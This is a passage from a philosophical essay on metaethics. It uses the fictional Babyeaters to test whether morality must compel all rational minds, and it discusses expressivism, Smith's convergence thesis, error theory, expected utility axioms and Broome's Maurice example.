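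A defender of the theory could reduce the problem by saying that the meaning of "right" depends on the whole community, not on each speaker alone. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on how other people use the word. If "right" gets its reference from the values of humans generally, a man whose deepest values are cruel can mean the same thing by "right" as his neighbours do and be fundamentally wrong. Yudkowsky's remarks about a psychopath suggest this version of the theory. Three people find a pie, and one of them, the psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky would tell him that fairness is everyone getting a third of the pie, not whatever everyone thinks is fair. Even on this version, though, humanity as a whole could not be wrong about its fundamental values.

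### Should preferences fix what "right" refers to?

Chappell also objected to letting preferences settle what "right" refers to. Simple subjectivism, which says that "right" just means "what I want", is an implausible account of the word's meaning. Yudkowsky uses our wants to explain why the word has its meaning, rather than making them part of that meaning, and Chappell thinks this only moves the problem. One reader complained that he was assuming what he needed to prove.

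He does have a reason, though. Everest might well merit a name for being the highest mountain. The fact that I happen to value a certain collection of goods seems a weaker reason to call that collection "right", since the Babyeaters value something else just as firmly.

A participant who admired Chappell's summary replied that nothing more objective is available. Information about morality exists only in the minds of complex creatures such as humans, and many possible minds do not contain it. Yudkowsky doubts that we should even want an outside source. If a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness and ordered us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey. This is the best argument for his approach, because anyone who refuses the order is already using a standard that did not come from the light. But a realist such as Parfit would also refuse,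 and would say the light was wrong about what we have reason to do.

If that is so, Chappell would rather be an error theorist than call something else "morality". A child who discovers that her mother left the coin under the pillow doesn't conclude that the tooth fairy exists and is her mother. One of his opponents replied that we drop parts of a concept all the time. If we found a magical sprite who collected teeth but travelled underground on a termite, most people would say that the tooth fairy burrows rather than flies.

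Yudkowsky's "right" lies somewhere between the mother and the sprite. It keeps much of the ordinary idea, since murder would stay wrong even if we came to like it, people can be badly mistaken about what is right, and moral argument can correct them. But unlike that idea, it has no authority over minds that do not share our values. Whether the name still fits depends on how essential that authority was, which Chappell and the commenter had disagreed about from the beginning.

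### Expressing a norm

Another response to the open question is to stop looking for something that "right" or "rational" names. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson did this in the mid-twentieth century. Peter Railton discusses him in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a collection on Gibbard's work edited by Billy Dunaway and David Plunkett. Stevenson imagined someone who defines "valuable" as whatever produces the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and then learns that the happiest society would be like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. This person may well think that such happiness requires giving up too much, but the definition makes what is given up irrelevant. Stevenson took this to count against the definition.

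This kind of objection would have much less force against Yudkowsky's standard, because that standard already includes whatever considerations would change our minds. But Stevenson thought that even defining "valuable" as what we would settle on after careful deliberation settles by definition a question that people should be able to ask. He thought that when we wonder what is valuable, we are trying to decide what to favour, and no definition can do that for us.

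Gibbard and the British philosopher Simon Blackburn developed this idea into modern *expressivism*. Expressivists hold that judging something to be wrong or irrational is basically wanting, planning or feeling something, rather than believing a description, and that moral language expresses these states of mind. Expressing a state is different from reporting it. A spectator who boos a referee shows disapproval without making a statement about his own psychology.

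In Gibbard's first version of the theory, from *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the state of mind is the acceptance of norms. As Sinnott-Armstrong explains in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, calling something rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it, so calling it irrational expresses acceptance of norms that rule it out.

Gibbard describes an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. She knows all the relevant facts, has imagined the outcome vividly, and has no other aims that conflict with this one. She is an idealisation and isn't meant to portray people who have the illness. If "irrational" meant "incoherent or badly informed", anyone who called her irrational would be contradicting himself. But people can call her irrational without confusion, and others can agree with them about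 every detail of her psychology and still think it rational for her to starve. Gibbard's explanation is that her critics accept norms that forbid starving to death for the sake of one's figure, while her defenders accept norms that permit whatever a coherent and informed agent most wants.

This means that the Humean principle that no intrinsic desire is contrary to reason expresses a permissive norm rather than a truth about the meaning of "reason", so it cannot settle the argument before anyone looks at particular desires. People who do not accept the norm can reject the principle. Gibbard himself did not accept it. Railton quotes Gibbard's remark, in a later book, that "There are many things it would be logically coherent to desire but crazy".

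A human can now make the same criticism of the Babyeaters. Some norms apply only to people who accept them, like the rules of a private game, but a person can also accept a norm that applies to everyone. Someone who accepts a universal norm against wanting to eat children can call the Babyeaters unreasonable, however coherent and sincere they are, because the norm forbids the desire even in creatures who reject the norm. Claim 2 is then false.

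The expressivist can also explain why eating babies would still be wrong if we came to like it, without treating "wrong" as the name of anything. We judge that possibility by the norms we accept now, and those norms don't make a child's life depend on what adults enjoy. A subjectivist, who thinks that moral judgments *report* our attitudes, has more trouble, because in the imagined case we would have different attitudes to report. But Nate Charlow, another contributor to the collection, argues that some of Gibbard's optional commitments make his theory hard to distinguish from a sophisticated subjectivism.

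In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard explained normative judgments in terms of plans. To judge that a Babyeater parent ought to spare its child is to plan to spare the child if one is ever in exactly that parent's position, with its upbringing and desires. This plan seems strange, because no human will be in that position, and a human who somehow was would want to eat the child. But people do something similar when they argue about what a historical figure should have done. They work out what to do in his place, and they can decide on something other than what he did.

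Expressivists would probably translate the alien word differently from Yudkowsky. If a word means "good" because of its role in guiding choices, and not because of the things people apply it to, then the Babyeaters' word means "good", and the software in the story translated it correctly.

Blackburn shares Gibbard's general approach but disagrees with him about which states of mind are basic. Gibbard doubted that ordinary desires and feelings could explain how norms govern people, so he made the acceptance of norms a distinct kind of state. Blackburn thinks no such special state is needed. When we worry that our anger or disgust may be unjustified, he attributes the worry to a self-consciousness that develops naturally in social creatures. Babyeaters are social creatures too, and one of them might worry in the same way about its tenderness towards a child.

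### Longer sentences

Expressivists have to explain sentences that mention a moral judgment without making it. A person who says "If the aliens' desire is contrary to reason, they are not fully reasonable" has not criticised the desire, so he can't be expressing a norm against it. This is called the Frege–Geach problem, and it matters here because the argument from the four claims uses such sentences.

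Gibbard's solution in 1990 was to consider pairs consisting of a possible world, *w*, and a complete system of norms, *n*. The world settles every question of fact, and the system settles what is permitted in every situation. Each statement rules out some of the pairs:

- "The Babyeaters eat their young" rules out every pair whose *w* contains no such practice, whatever *n* is.
- "Wanting to eat one's young is contrary to reason" rules out every pair whose *n* permits the desire.
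- The conditional sentence rules out only those pairs in which *n* forbids the aliens' desire and the aliens still count as fully reasonable.

An argument is valid if its conclusion allows every pair that its premises allow. So anyone who accepts both the conditional and a norm against the desire has to conclude that the aliens are not fully reasonable. An expressivist can therefore follow the reasoning about the veto, in either direction, as well as anyone else.

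### How this differs from what a realist says

Chappell and an expressivist could agree that the aliens are unreasonable, that they would be unreasonable even if every human thought otherwise, and that nothing in the aliens' psychology has to support the criticism. The expressivist can also say that all this is *true*. Many expressivists accept a minimalist view of truth, on which "It is true that the aliens are unreasonable" adds nothing to "The aliens are unreasonable". Anyone who accepts the norm can therefore assert both. Blackburn calls the project of recovering realist language from an expressivist starting point *quasi-realism*.

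Gibbard asked how his position falls short of full moral realism but declined to give a definite answer. Dunaway proposes one in his chapter of the collection. He thinks realists are committed to the metaphysical claim that the explanatory properties in their theory are to some extent *fundamental*, meaning roughly that they belong to the basic structure of reality. He draws a comparison with the philosopher George Berkeley, who accepted that material objects exist but thought they were only collections of ideas. Almost everyone agrees that Berkeley was not a realist about material objects, even though he could say that the table is in the next room.

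By this test, Chappell and Gibbard agree in their verdict on the Babyeaters but disagree about what explains it. Gibbard can explain why humans condemn the winnowing and Babyeaters approve of it by describing how each species came to accept its norms. A realist will say that this leaves out the fact that the humans are right. Gibbard can agree that they are right, but he explains this agreement as another expression of the norms he accepts.

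The two views also differ over self-doubt, which matters outside metaphysics too. Blackburn explains the thought "I might be wrong about this" as the thought that I might give up my view if I were better informed, more sensitive or more imaginative. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan objected that this explanation fails for a person's most stable moral views, those that would survive every change the person counts as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, I seem unable to think that my own most stable views are mistaken, though I can think this of *yours*. Egan's objection resembles Chappell's charge of infallibility against Yudkowsky, although expressivists do not make anyone's values right by definition.

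If Egan is right, an expressivist can take the aliens' view seriously only while he thinks some improvement in himself might lead him to share it. Chappell doesn't have this difficulty, since he already thinks he is presumably not fully reasonable. He can wonder whether the Babyeaters are right about the winnowing and whether humans would remain wrong even after perfect reflection.

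## Whether moral truths must persuade every rational mind

Harman, Foot and Yudkowsky all reject claim 1, that moral requirements are standards that all fully reasonable agents share. Chappell thinks that anyone who rejects it has stopped talking about morality. The claim is appealing largely because morality is thought to be universal, but "universal" has at least three senses, and only one of them could give the aliens a veto over morality.

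### Three senses of "universal"

A moral claim can be universal in *scope*, meaning it applies to everyone, as a park's ban on litter applies even to tourists who can't read the sign. It can also be universal in *truth*, meaning it is true from every standpoint. The Eiffel Tower is over 300 metres tall wherever one stands, but whether it is on the left depends on one's position. A claim can also be universal in *persuasion*, meaning everyone who heard the case for it would accept it.

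A claim can be universal in one of these ways and not in the others. "Everyone should wear a hat on Thursdays" has universal scope but is false. "Anna should return Ben's bicycle" is only about Anna but may be true from every standpoint. The claim that the tower is over 300 metres tall would be true even if some visitor distrusted every measurement of it.

The Babyeaters' refusal to accept that eating babies is wrong shows that this claim doesn't persuade everyone, but not that the prohibition exempts them or is true only from a human standpoint. To draw either of those conclusions from their refusal, one has to assume that a moral truth would persuade everyone, or at least every fully reasonable agent. Claim 1 supplies the second, more limited version of this assumption.

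Many philosophers have accepted something like this addition. *An Alternative to Relativism* describes common sense as combining three ideas: moral beliefs can be true or false, the true ones are not true merely relative to someone, and everyone would converge on them under ideal conditions. The paper rejects the third idea and says that the other two then seem hard to keep. Patrick Hassan discusses the thesis that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would survive among rational, open-minded people who knew all the non-moral facts. He finds this thesis in the work of Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, and of Parfit, who was sure that there are, and he names Sarah McGrath as a philosopher who rejects it.

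### Arguments that would convince any mind

Yudkowsky thinks that no argument would persuade every possible mind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about two to the trillionth power of them, so a statement about all of them has that many chances to be false. This suggests that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind rejects it. But the count doesn't prove this, since some statements are true of all these minds however many there are, such as the statement that none of them needs more than a trillion bits to specify.

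Yudkowsky's second argument is about how minds work physically. Suppose a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The argument could convince this mind too only if something that nobody built into it appeared and stopped the little man. He concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds", not of arguments.

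He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that can review the machine's program and overrule it. On his view, the program is the mind, so there is no one else to appeal to. If we removed every assumption from a mind to find a perfectly impartial philosopher underneath, we would be left with something like a rock.

So if a truth had to persuade every possible mind, there would be no truths in morality, mathematics or science. When the LessWrong contributor Chris Hallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument also applies to mathematics and science, another reader was astonished and insisted that both obviously contain universally compelling arguments. Hallquist replied in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, using a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who was also a mathematician.

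In the dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the two characters discuss a simple piece of geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise asks Achilles to imagine someone who accepts A and B but doesn't accept Z. Achilles suggests a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z. So Achilles needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after D he will need another. The Tortoise agrees to each premise but refuses to *infer* Z from them, and nobody can supply that inference by adding more premises.

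The two sides of the triangle are equal whether or not the Tortoise accepts that they are. Hallquist makes the same point about people who believe the Earth is a few thousand years old. It used to disturb him that some of them might not be persuaded by any evidence. He came to think that even if evidence could persuade every human, some possible mind would remain unpersuaded, and that this has no bearing on how old the Earth is. He thinks we should be no more disturbed by minds that no moral argument can persuade.

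The comparison removes one objection to moral truth, but it doesn't show that moral truths exist. A participant in the 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's theory doubted that they do, because people who agree that pain is bad may have no idea how to weigh one person's pain against the annoyance of many others. Someone else replied that the axioms for the natural numbers also leave some questions open, and we still think they describe something. The doubter answered that nearly everyone at least agrees on those axioms, and that much of what we want to know about numbers follows from them. If moral truths were independent of our minds, ethics would probably look more like arithmetic than it does. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from disagreement among humans, and the aliens add nothing to that evidence.

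### Minds that function

Several of Hallquist's readers thought he had argued against a view nobody holds. People who believe in universally compelling arguments, they said, mean that certain arguments would convince any mind that is sane and intelligent enough, not that they would convince rocks or minds that can't draw an inference. One reader argued that all sane and intelligent minds would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as good approximations, but that no argument would make such a mind value life, beauty or justice if it wanted only to make paperclips. The reader added that this contrast becomes more interesting if we also consider Babyeaters.

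Someone else argued for counting only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, which roughly means that they tend to get more of what they want than if they hadn't wanted it. A mind that wants to live, believes that drinking a certain poison would kill it, and concludes that it should therefore drink the poison would soon die, so we needn't worry about its opinion. If we exclude such minds, some arguments are universally compelling after all, at least in mathematics.

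Critics called this a dodge, because if "sane" just means "reasons the way we do", it is trivially true that all sane minds accept our arguments. Yudkowsky had already mocked this move in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, remarking that one can always declare that anything which thinks differently is by definition not a mind. A defender answered that sanity means a tendency to reach true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence, and that our belief that good logic helps with this is not part of the definition.

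That seems right about logic. But another reader asked why the paperclip machine, which reaches no true conclusions about morality, doesn't then count as insufficiently sane. Chappell could say the same about the Babyeaters. If we instead test for sanity by asking whether a mind functions, the Babyeaters pass easily, since they have built starships. Considering only functioning minds therefore removes the Tortoise's threat to mathematics but leaves the aliens' threat to morality. Anyone who thinks the aliens might have a veto still has to explain why a moral truth should need the agreement of every functioning mind when it doesn't need that of every mind.

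### Smith's convergence thesis

Michael Smith tried to explain this in *The Moral Problem* (1994), long before he turned to the argument from agency. He thought that intrinsic desires, unlike beliefs, are neither true nor false. Two people could each have informed, general and coherent desires and still want very different things. If what is desirable depended on such desires, it would depend on what each person happened to want at the start, which seemed to him too arbitrary to give anyone a real reason. He therefore proposed that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires.

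Smith meant the convergence to include every possible being whose desires are beyond rational criticism, not just those who exist. He asks us to imagine that everyone in the actual world wanted only that there be as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be an accident, because the inhabitants of some other possible world might all want something else.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) explains what Smith means by full rationality. Smith's fully rational agents have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, in roughly Williams's sense. They are also free of conditions such as depression, and they want their desires to be coherent. Smith chose not to require them to reach any particular conclusion. This makes his thesis more ambitious than Chappell's, because he hoped to say who is rational without first saying what is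 good.

Smith argued that differences in taste, such as preferring beer or wine, need not prevent rational agents from agreeing about reasons. He preferred beer, but he could agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the local wine bar. A taste is part of a person's circumstances, and rational agents might all agree about what to do in each set of circumstances. Sobel praises this answer but points out that it doesn't cover what Gibbard calls *ideals*. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and they would have to share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing well.

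The Babyeaters think the winnowing is good, not just a matter of taste, and presumably they would want to continue it even if they lost their enthusiasm. So if one of them could meet all of Smith's conditions and keep this ideal, fully rational agents would not converge.

On Smith's thesis as he stated it, a single coherent holdout would abolish all normative reasons, not just the moral ones, which is much worse than the alien veto the LessWrong commenter feared. Sobel finds it absurd that he would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him, just because some possible agent had different ideals. He suggests a weaker thesis, on which a person has a reason to do a particular thing only if all rational agents would converge on wanting it in those circumstances. A holdout would then cancel only the reasons it disputes. A Babyeater would still cancel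 our reason to spare children, though not our reason to avoid pain, so the aliens would keep the veto the commenter objected to. And since the thesis covers all possible rational agents, for almost any reason there may be one who disputes it.

Sobel rejects the weaker thesis too. He likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and he thinks this gives him a reason to choose chocolate whatever other rational agents want. When Smith complains that such a reason would be arbitrary, he assumes that Humeans are wrong, because they think reasons arise from preferences like this one. Smith had also argued that without convergence we would talk past one another, because each speaker would mean "a reason for me". Sobel replies that two Humeans can disagree about whether a third person has a reason to do something, because both are asking what that person would want after deliberating properly.

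In *Michael Smith and the daleks* (1999), Lenman similarly argued that Smith had not shown that our moral commitments depend on expecting every rational agent to share them, or that they would suffer if we could justify them only from within our own outlook. Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that these criticisms were misdirected and that the view behind them was implausible.

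### Whether rational agents would agree

Smith was optimistic that fully rational agents would converge. He pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have resolved disagreements through argument that once looked as entrenched as any today. He thought the best explanation was that we are gradually discovering moral truths that are far from obvious.

Sobel doubts that the history supports this. Much of the moral argument that produced agreement relied on false beliefs and bad logic. It was often addressed to people who were in no position to object, or who already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. Much of it also appealed to religious authority, which Smith did not expect fully informed people to rely on. To support his prediction, Smith would need cases in which good arguments led radically different cultures to agree. Even those cases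 would all involve humans, so we could learn little from them about the Babyeaters.

*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) offers a more hopeful comparison. We could describe a priori truths, which people can know without observation, as the beliefs everyone would converge on after making their views as informed, coherent and unified as possible. If we replace these beliefs with desires, we get roughly Smith's account of what is valuable. The post claims that we have just as much reason to expect the desires to converge as the beliefs. But if Hallquist is right, even the beliefs would not converge among all possible minds, so the comparison may be a better argument against using convergence as a test than for expecting it to happen.

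In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says he failed to show that ideal reasoners would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, named Shinger and Shcanlon. Each works hard to make their moral beliefs and desires coherent, considers the other's premises carefully, and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. At least one of them must have started from bad premises, but Smith can't say which. He can't identify the good premises as the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that anything is desirable. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on groupthink and intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he had no way of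 recognising either without already knowing the right answer.

If two human philosophers can end up like this, a human and a Babyeater surely can. Smith still thinks that moral facts must be available to ideal reasoners, because facts hidden even from them could not help people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do. He grants that McGrath's kind of realism, which does not require convergence, is a possible position, but he thinks it is no use to anyone who became a realist because he believed that morality gives every agent reasons. This is the best motive for accepting claim 1, but it explains why we would want the claim to be true rather than why it is true. It also does not apply well to the Babyeaters and the children they eat, who will not get along whatever the facts are.

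### Giving up claim 4

Smith acknowledges that some readers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from his book, that if morality requires convergence and there is none, then nothing is morally desirable. He mentions Richard Joyce, whose *The Myth of Morality* (2001) defends the error theory. J. L. Mackie had given the theory its best-known statement in 1977.

An error theory of some subject combines a claim about what people mean with a claim about what exists. Atheists, for example, think that religious people are talking about a god and that there isn't one. Error theorists about morality think that moral judgments attribute reasons that bind everyone, regardless of what they want, and that there are no such reasons. Zhou and Borchert call the case for this the Metaphysical Argument.

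An error theorist can accept claims 1 to 3. She takes claim 1 to describe what moral requirements would have to be like, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can agree that ghosts walk through walls. She agrees that the Babyeaters are fully reasonable and don't accept the standard against eating babies, and she concludes that eating babies is not wrong. She needn't think it is morally permissible either. Someone who doesn't believe in witchcraft will deny that an accused woman is a wicked witch, but won't call her a good one. The error theorist may still hate what the aliens do and join an expedition to stop it.

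Chappell is not an error theorist, but he recommends the view to naturalists over Yudkowsky's. When his admirer in the 2011 discussion said that nothing more objective than Yudkowsky's theory is available, Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer it to an error theory. An error theorist can agree that nothing more objective is available. She also agrees with Chappell about what morality would have to be, and disagrees only about whether it exists. He would rather a naturalist kept the concept of morality and said that nothing fits it, as with the tooth fairy.

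This is consistent, but it requires believing that the worst atrocities in human history were not wrong, and most people will be more certain that they were wrong than that claim 1 is true. Zhou and Borchert describe another difficulty. Evidence seems to give people reasons for belief whatever they want. If error theorists reject moral reasons because nothing could bind us regardless of our desires, it seems they must also reject reasons for belief, which would leave no reason to believe the error theory. An error theorist may reply that the two kinds of reason are different, that she can accept the parallel without giving up reasons for belief, or that there are indeed no reasons for belief. Zhou and Borchert find problems with all three replies.

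### If it were right to kill babies

On Chappell's view, moral truths don't need the aliens' agreement, but his opponents can say that this creates a worse problem, because moral facts that don't depend on anything in us might turn out to be horrible. In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky proposes a question for a job interview: "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" Candidates who answer no must say when else they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who answer yes must say how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

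Yudkowsky also imagines a counterpart to the great light in the sky, a stone tablet inscribed with the moral truth, which turns out to be that pain is good. He asks what you would have wanted the tablet to read, and suggests that perhaps you should just do that. One reader objected that he would try to follow the tablet and treat his own intuitions as mistaken, because that is what "morality" means. He didn't think he could write his own tablet, since a psychopath could do the same.

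Yudkowsky worries that belief in an outside authority can switch off people's ordinary decency. He cites a 1966 study in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed everyone in Jericho. 66% approved of what Joshua and the Israelites did, and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children heard the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% of them approved, while 75% completely disapproved. The difference may owe as much to the children's loyalty to their own people as to their respect for God. The worry also may not apply to a realist like Parfit, who doesn't ask anyone to obey a command.

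Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, makes a more careful version of the charge by looking at the conditions under which people would give up their moral commitments. A man who would stop caring for his partner if he learned that she had been deceiving him for five years may be decent, but a man who would stop if she gained weight is not, even if she never does. Hayward also thinks it is wrong to believe sincerely that nothing matters if the New York Mets lose tonight, as a baseball fan in his example does, or that everything is permitted if God is dead, as Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov says.

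Parfit held that nothing would matter if there were no irreducibly normative truths. He also held that these truths have no effects, so the world we experience would be exactly the same without them. Hayward's partner would still be in pain, and he would still have made her the same promises. Hayward thinks it would be a betrayal to give up his commitment to her because these truths didn't exist. A Babyeater child could make a similar complaint if a human who had come to rescue it turned back for that reason, since the child would still suffer and protest just as it does now.

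Hayward suggests that the objection also applies to people who demand that morality be universal or compelling to every rational agent. If so, it counts against claim 1. Anyone who holds that claim must say that eating babies is not wrong if a fully reasonable Babyeater is possible. But the wrongness of killing a child does not seem to depend on whether some alien could be coherent.

Realists reply that the basic moral truths could not have been different. A tablet that read "pain is good" would have to be false, just like one that read "two and two make five". The condition in "If there were no normative truths, nothing would matter" is then impossible, so the partner and the child are not at risk. On this view, Yudkowsky's interview question is a bit like asking what you would do if seven were an even number.

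Hayward has two answers. First, he thinks we can judge people by their attitudes to impossible situations. Unicorns can't exist, at least not with their magical powers, but a person willing to torture one has something wrong with him. Second, the realist has shown only that *if* there are irreducibly normative truths, they are necessary. Believers say the same about God, and some of them have become atheists. A realist could likewise become convinced, perhaps by good arguments, that there are no such truths, and Hayward asks what she would do about her partner then.

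A realist could say that she would keep the commitment and give up the theory. People often believe a conditional that they would drop if they learned that its first part was true. Someone standing on a bridge may believe that if it had no piers, it would have collapsed. If an engineer shows him that it has no piers, he will conclude that something else must be holding it up. Similarly, a realist can be surer that a child's suffering matters than she is of any theory about what makes it matter. Hayward objects that realists who would fall back on another theory in this way can't explain, on their own view, what moral grounds they would have for doing so. He adds that if another theory would be good enough, there was never much need for realism.

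The second objection is less convincing than it looks, since people can have good reasons to prefer one theory and still regard another as a tolerable substitute. But a realist who gives this reply has to reject Chappell's advice that people who doubt that objective morality exists should conclude that there is no morality. If she met a Babyeater and could find no failure of reason in it, she would presumably give up claim 1 before claim 4, as she did on the bridge.

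## Whether instrumental reason can stand alone

To say that she finds no failure of reason in a Babyeater, a realist must know what counts as one. On one common view, the alien is reasonable as long as it is coherent and chooses good means to its ends. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, observes that philosophers often suggest something like this, and that it would mean that being moral is not always rational. The view makes it easy to defend claim 2, that the Babyeaters are fully reasonable, and it appeals to Humeans because it seems neutral about what anyone should want. Its critics argue that nobody can explain why we should be coherent, or why we should take the means to our ends, without relying on a standard that is not neutral.

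### What expected utility theory demands

Economists have a precise version of the neutral view. Sugden (1991) describes expected utility theory as the received theory of rational choice, at least within economics. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it a foundation in the 1940s, starting from an agent's preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is a lottery too, with a probability of 1. In their usual modern form, the axioms require four things:

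- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as getting B for certain.
- **Independence.** An agent who prefers A to B still prefers A when we add the same chance of some third outcome to both. Someone who likes tea better than coffee would rather have a ticket for tea if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails than a ticket for coffee on the same terms.

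Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

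Suppose that a Babyeater elder and a human visitor assign these utilities to what the tribe might do:

| Outcome | Elder's utility | Visitor's utility |
|---|---|---|
| The tribe holds the winnowing on the proper day | 100 | 0 |
| The tribe holds it a year late | 70 | 10 |
| The tribe never holds it | 0 | 100 |

We offer the elder a choice between a guaranteed late winnowing and a gamble with an 80% chance of a winnowing on the proper day and a 20% chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 to the elder, and the late winnowing is worth 70, so the elder gambles. If the chance of a winnowing on the proper day falls to 60%, the gamble is worth 60, and the elder accepts the delay.

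These choices satisfy all four axioms. The elder can compare any two lotteries, because each has an expected utility and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Its preferences are transitive because the order of numbers is. Continuity holds in this case because a gamble with a 70% chance of the proper day is worth 70, the same as a late winnowing. To test independence, we can toss a coin first and cancel the winnowing if it lands tails. The late winnowing is then worth 35 and the 80% gamble is worth 40, so the elder still prefers the gamble. Adding a third outcome in this way can shrink the difference between two lotteries, here from 10 to 5, but can't reverse it.

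None of this arithmetic depends on what a winnowing is. The visitor's column would pass the same tests, and so would a column about bottle tops. The elder may even satisfy the axioms better than most of us do, since *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (2009) considers experimental evidence that human beings consistently violate them.

The axioms may also demand too much. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that instrumental rationality is more permissive than expected utility theory. The best argument for separability, the requirement behind the independence axiom, is that people who violate it can end up badly off by their own standards after a series of choices. The paper argues that this fails if an agent's attitudes to risk are among its ends. An elder who hated gambling with the winnowing, and not only because of the possible losses, might then violate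 independence without being irrational. But relaxing the axioms this way gives us no grounds for criticising the aliens.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome argued that a Humean can't keep transitivity, which looks like the safest of the axioms. His 1993 chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes two kinds of Humean, both of whom think that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean also thinks that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while an extreme Humean does not. Anyone who thinks that the Babyeaters' coherence bears on how reasonable they are is a moderate.

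*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Broome's main example. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering when those are his options. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences form a circle, so they seem to violate transitivity.

Maurice can answer that we have described his options too crudely. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, but if he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he doesn't. He therefore counts these as two outcomes, and his ranking, from best to worst, is:

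1. staying at home when the alternative was Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering

All his choices fit this ranking, and it contains no circle.

Finer descriptions are often fair. Mamou recalls a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered a big one and a small one. Nobody would call this irrational, because taking the big apple is ruder when it leaves the host a small apple than when it leaves the host an orange.

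But the method would work for anyone. Suppose an elder prefers a spring winnowing to a summer one, a summer one to an autumn one, and an autumn one to a spring one. We can describe each outcome by what the elder gave up for it, so that "spring instead of summer" differs from "spring instead of autumn". The three seasons become six outcomes, each appearing in only one of the elder's choices, so the preferences can no longer form a circle. If we may always do this, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, and a moderate Humean is no different from an extreme one. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

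Broome considers two ways to block it. One is to count outcomes as different only if their difference makes it rational to prefer one. The other is to allow any distinction between outcomes, but to require indifference unless the distinction makes a preference rational. With either rule, we could tell the elder that giving up summer rather than autumn is not a difference worth caring about. But a Humean can't accept a rule that makes some preferences irrational because of what they are for. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must become extreme or stop being a Humean.

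If Broome is right, anyone who calls the Babyeaters coherent is either saying nothing about them or relying on a substantive standard. That would refute the principle that no intrinsic desire is contrary to reason, but it would not show that the Babyeaters are unreasonable. Broome's rules forbid preferences based on differences that don't matter. Whether someone eats a child matters to humans and aliens alike, but the rules don't specify which outcome to prefer.

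### What Maurice really cares about

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice minds looking like a coward, he is entitled to his finer description. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed it but doesn't care what the alternative to staying at home is, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, with Rome as the alternative, to mountaineering. Maurice will never face this choice, but he can still say which he would prefer.

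Mamou thinks Dreier's test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But her country has a historic rivalry with Italy, and she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but she fails Dreier's test, since she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was. Dreier could ask her about every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this would put too much of the burden of proof on the chooser.

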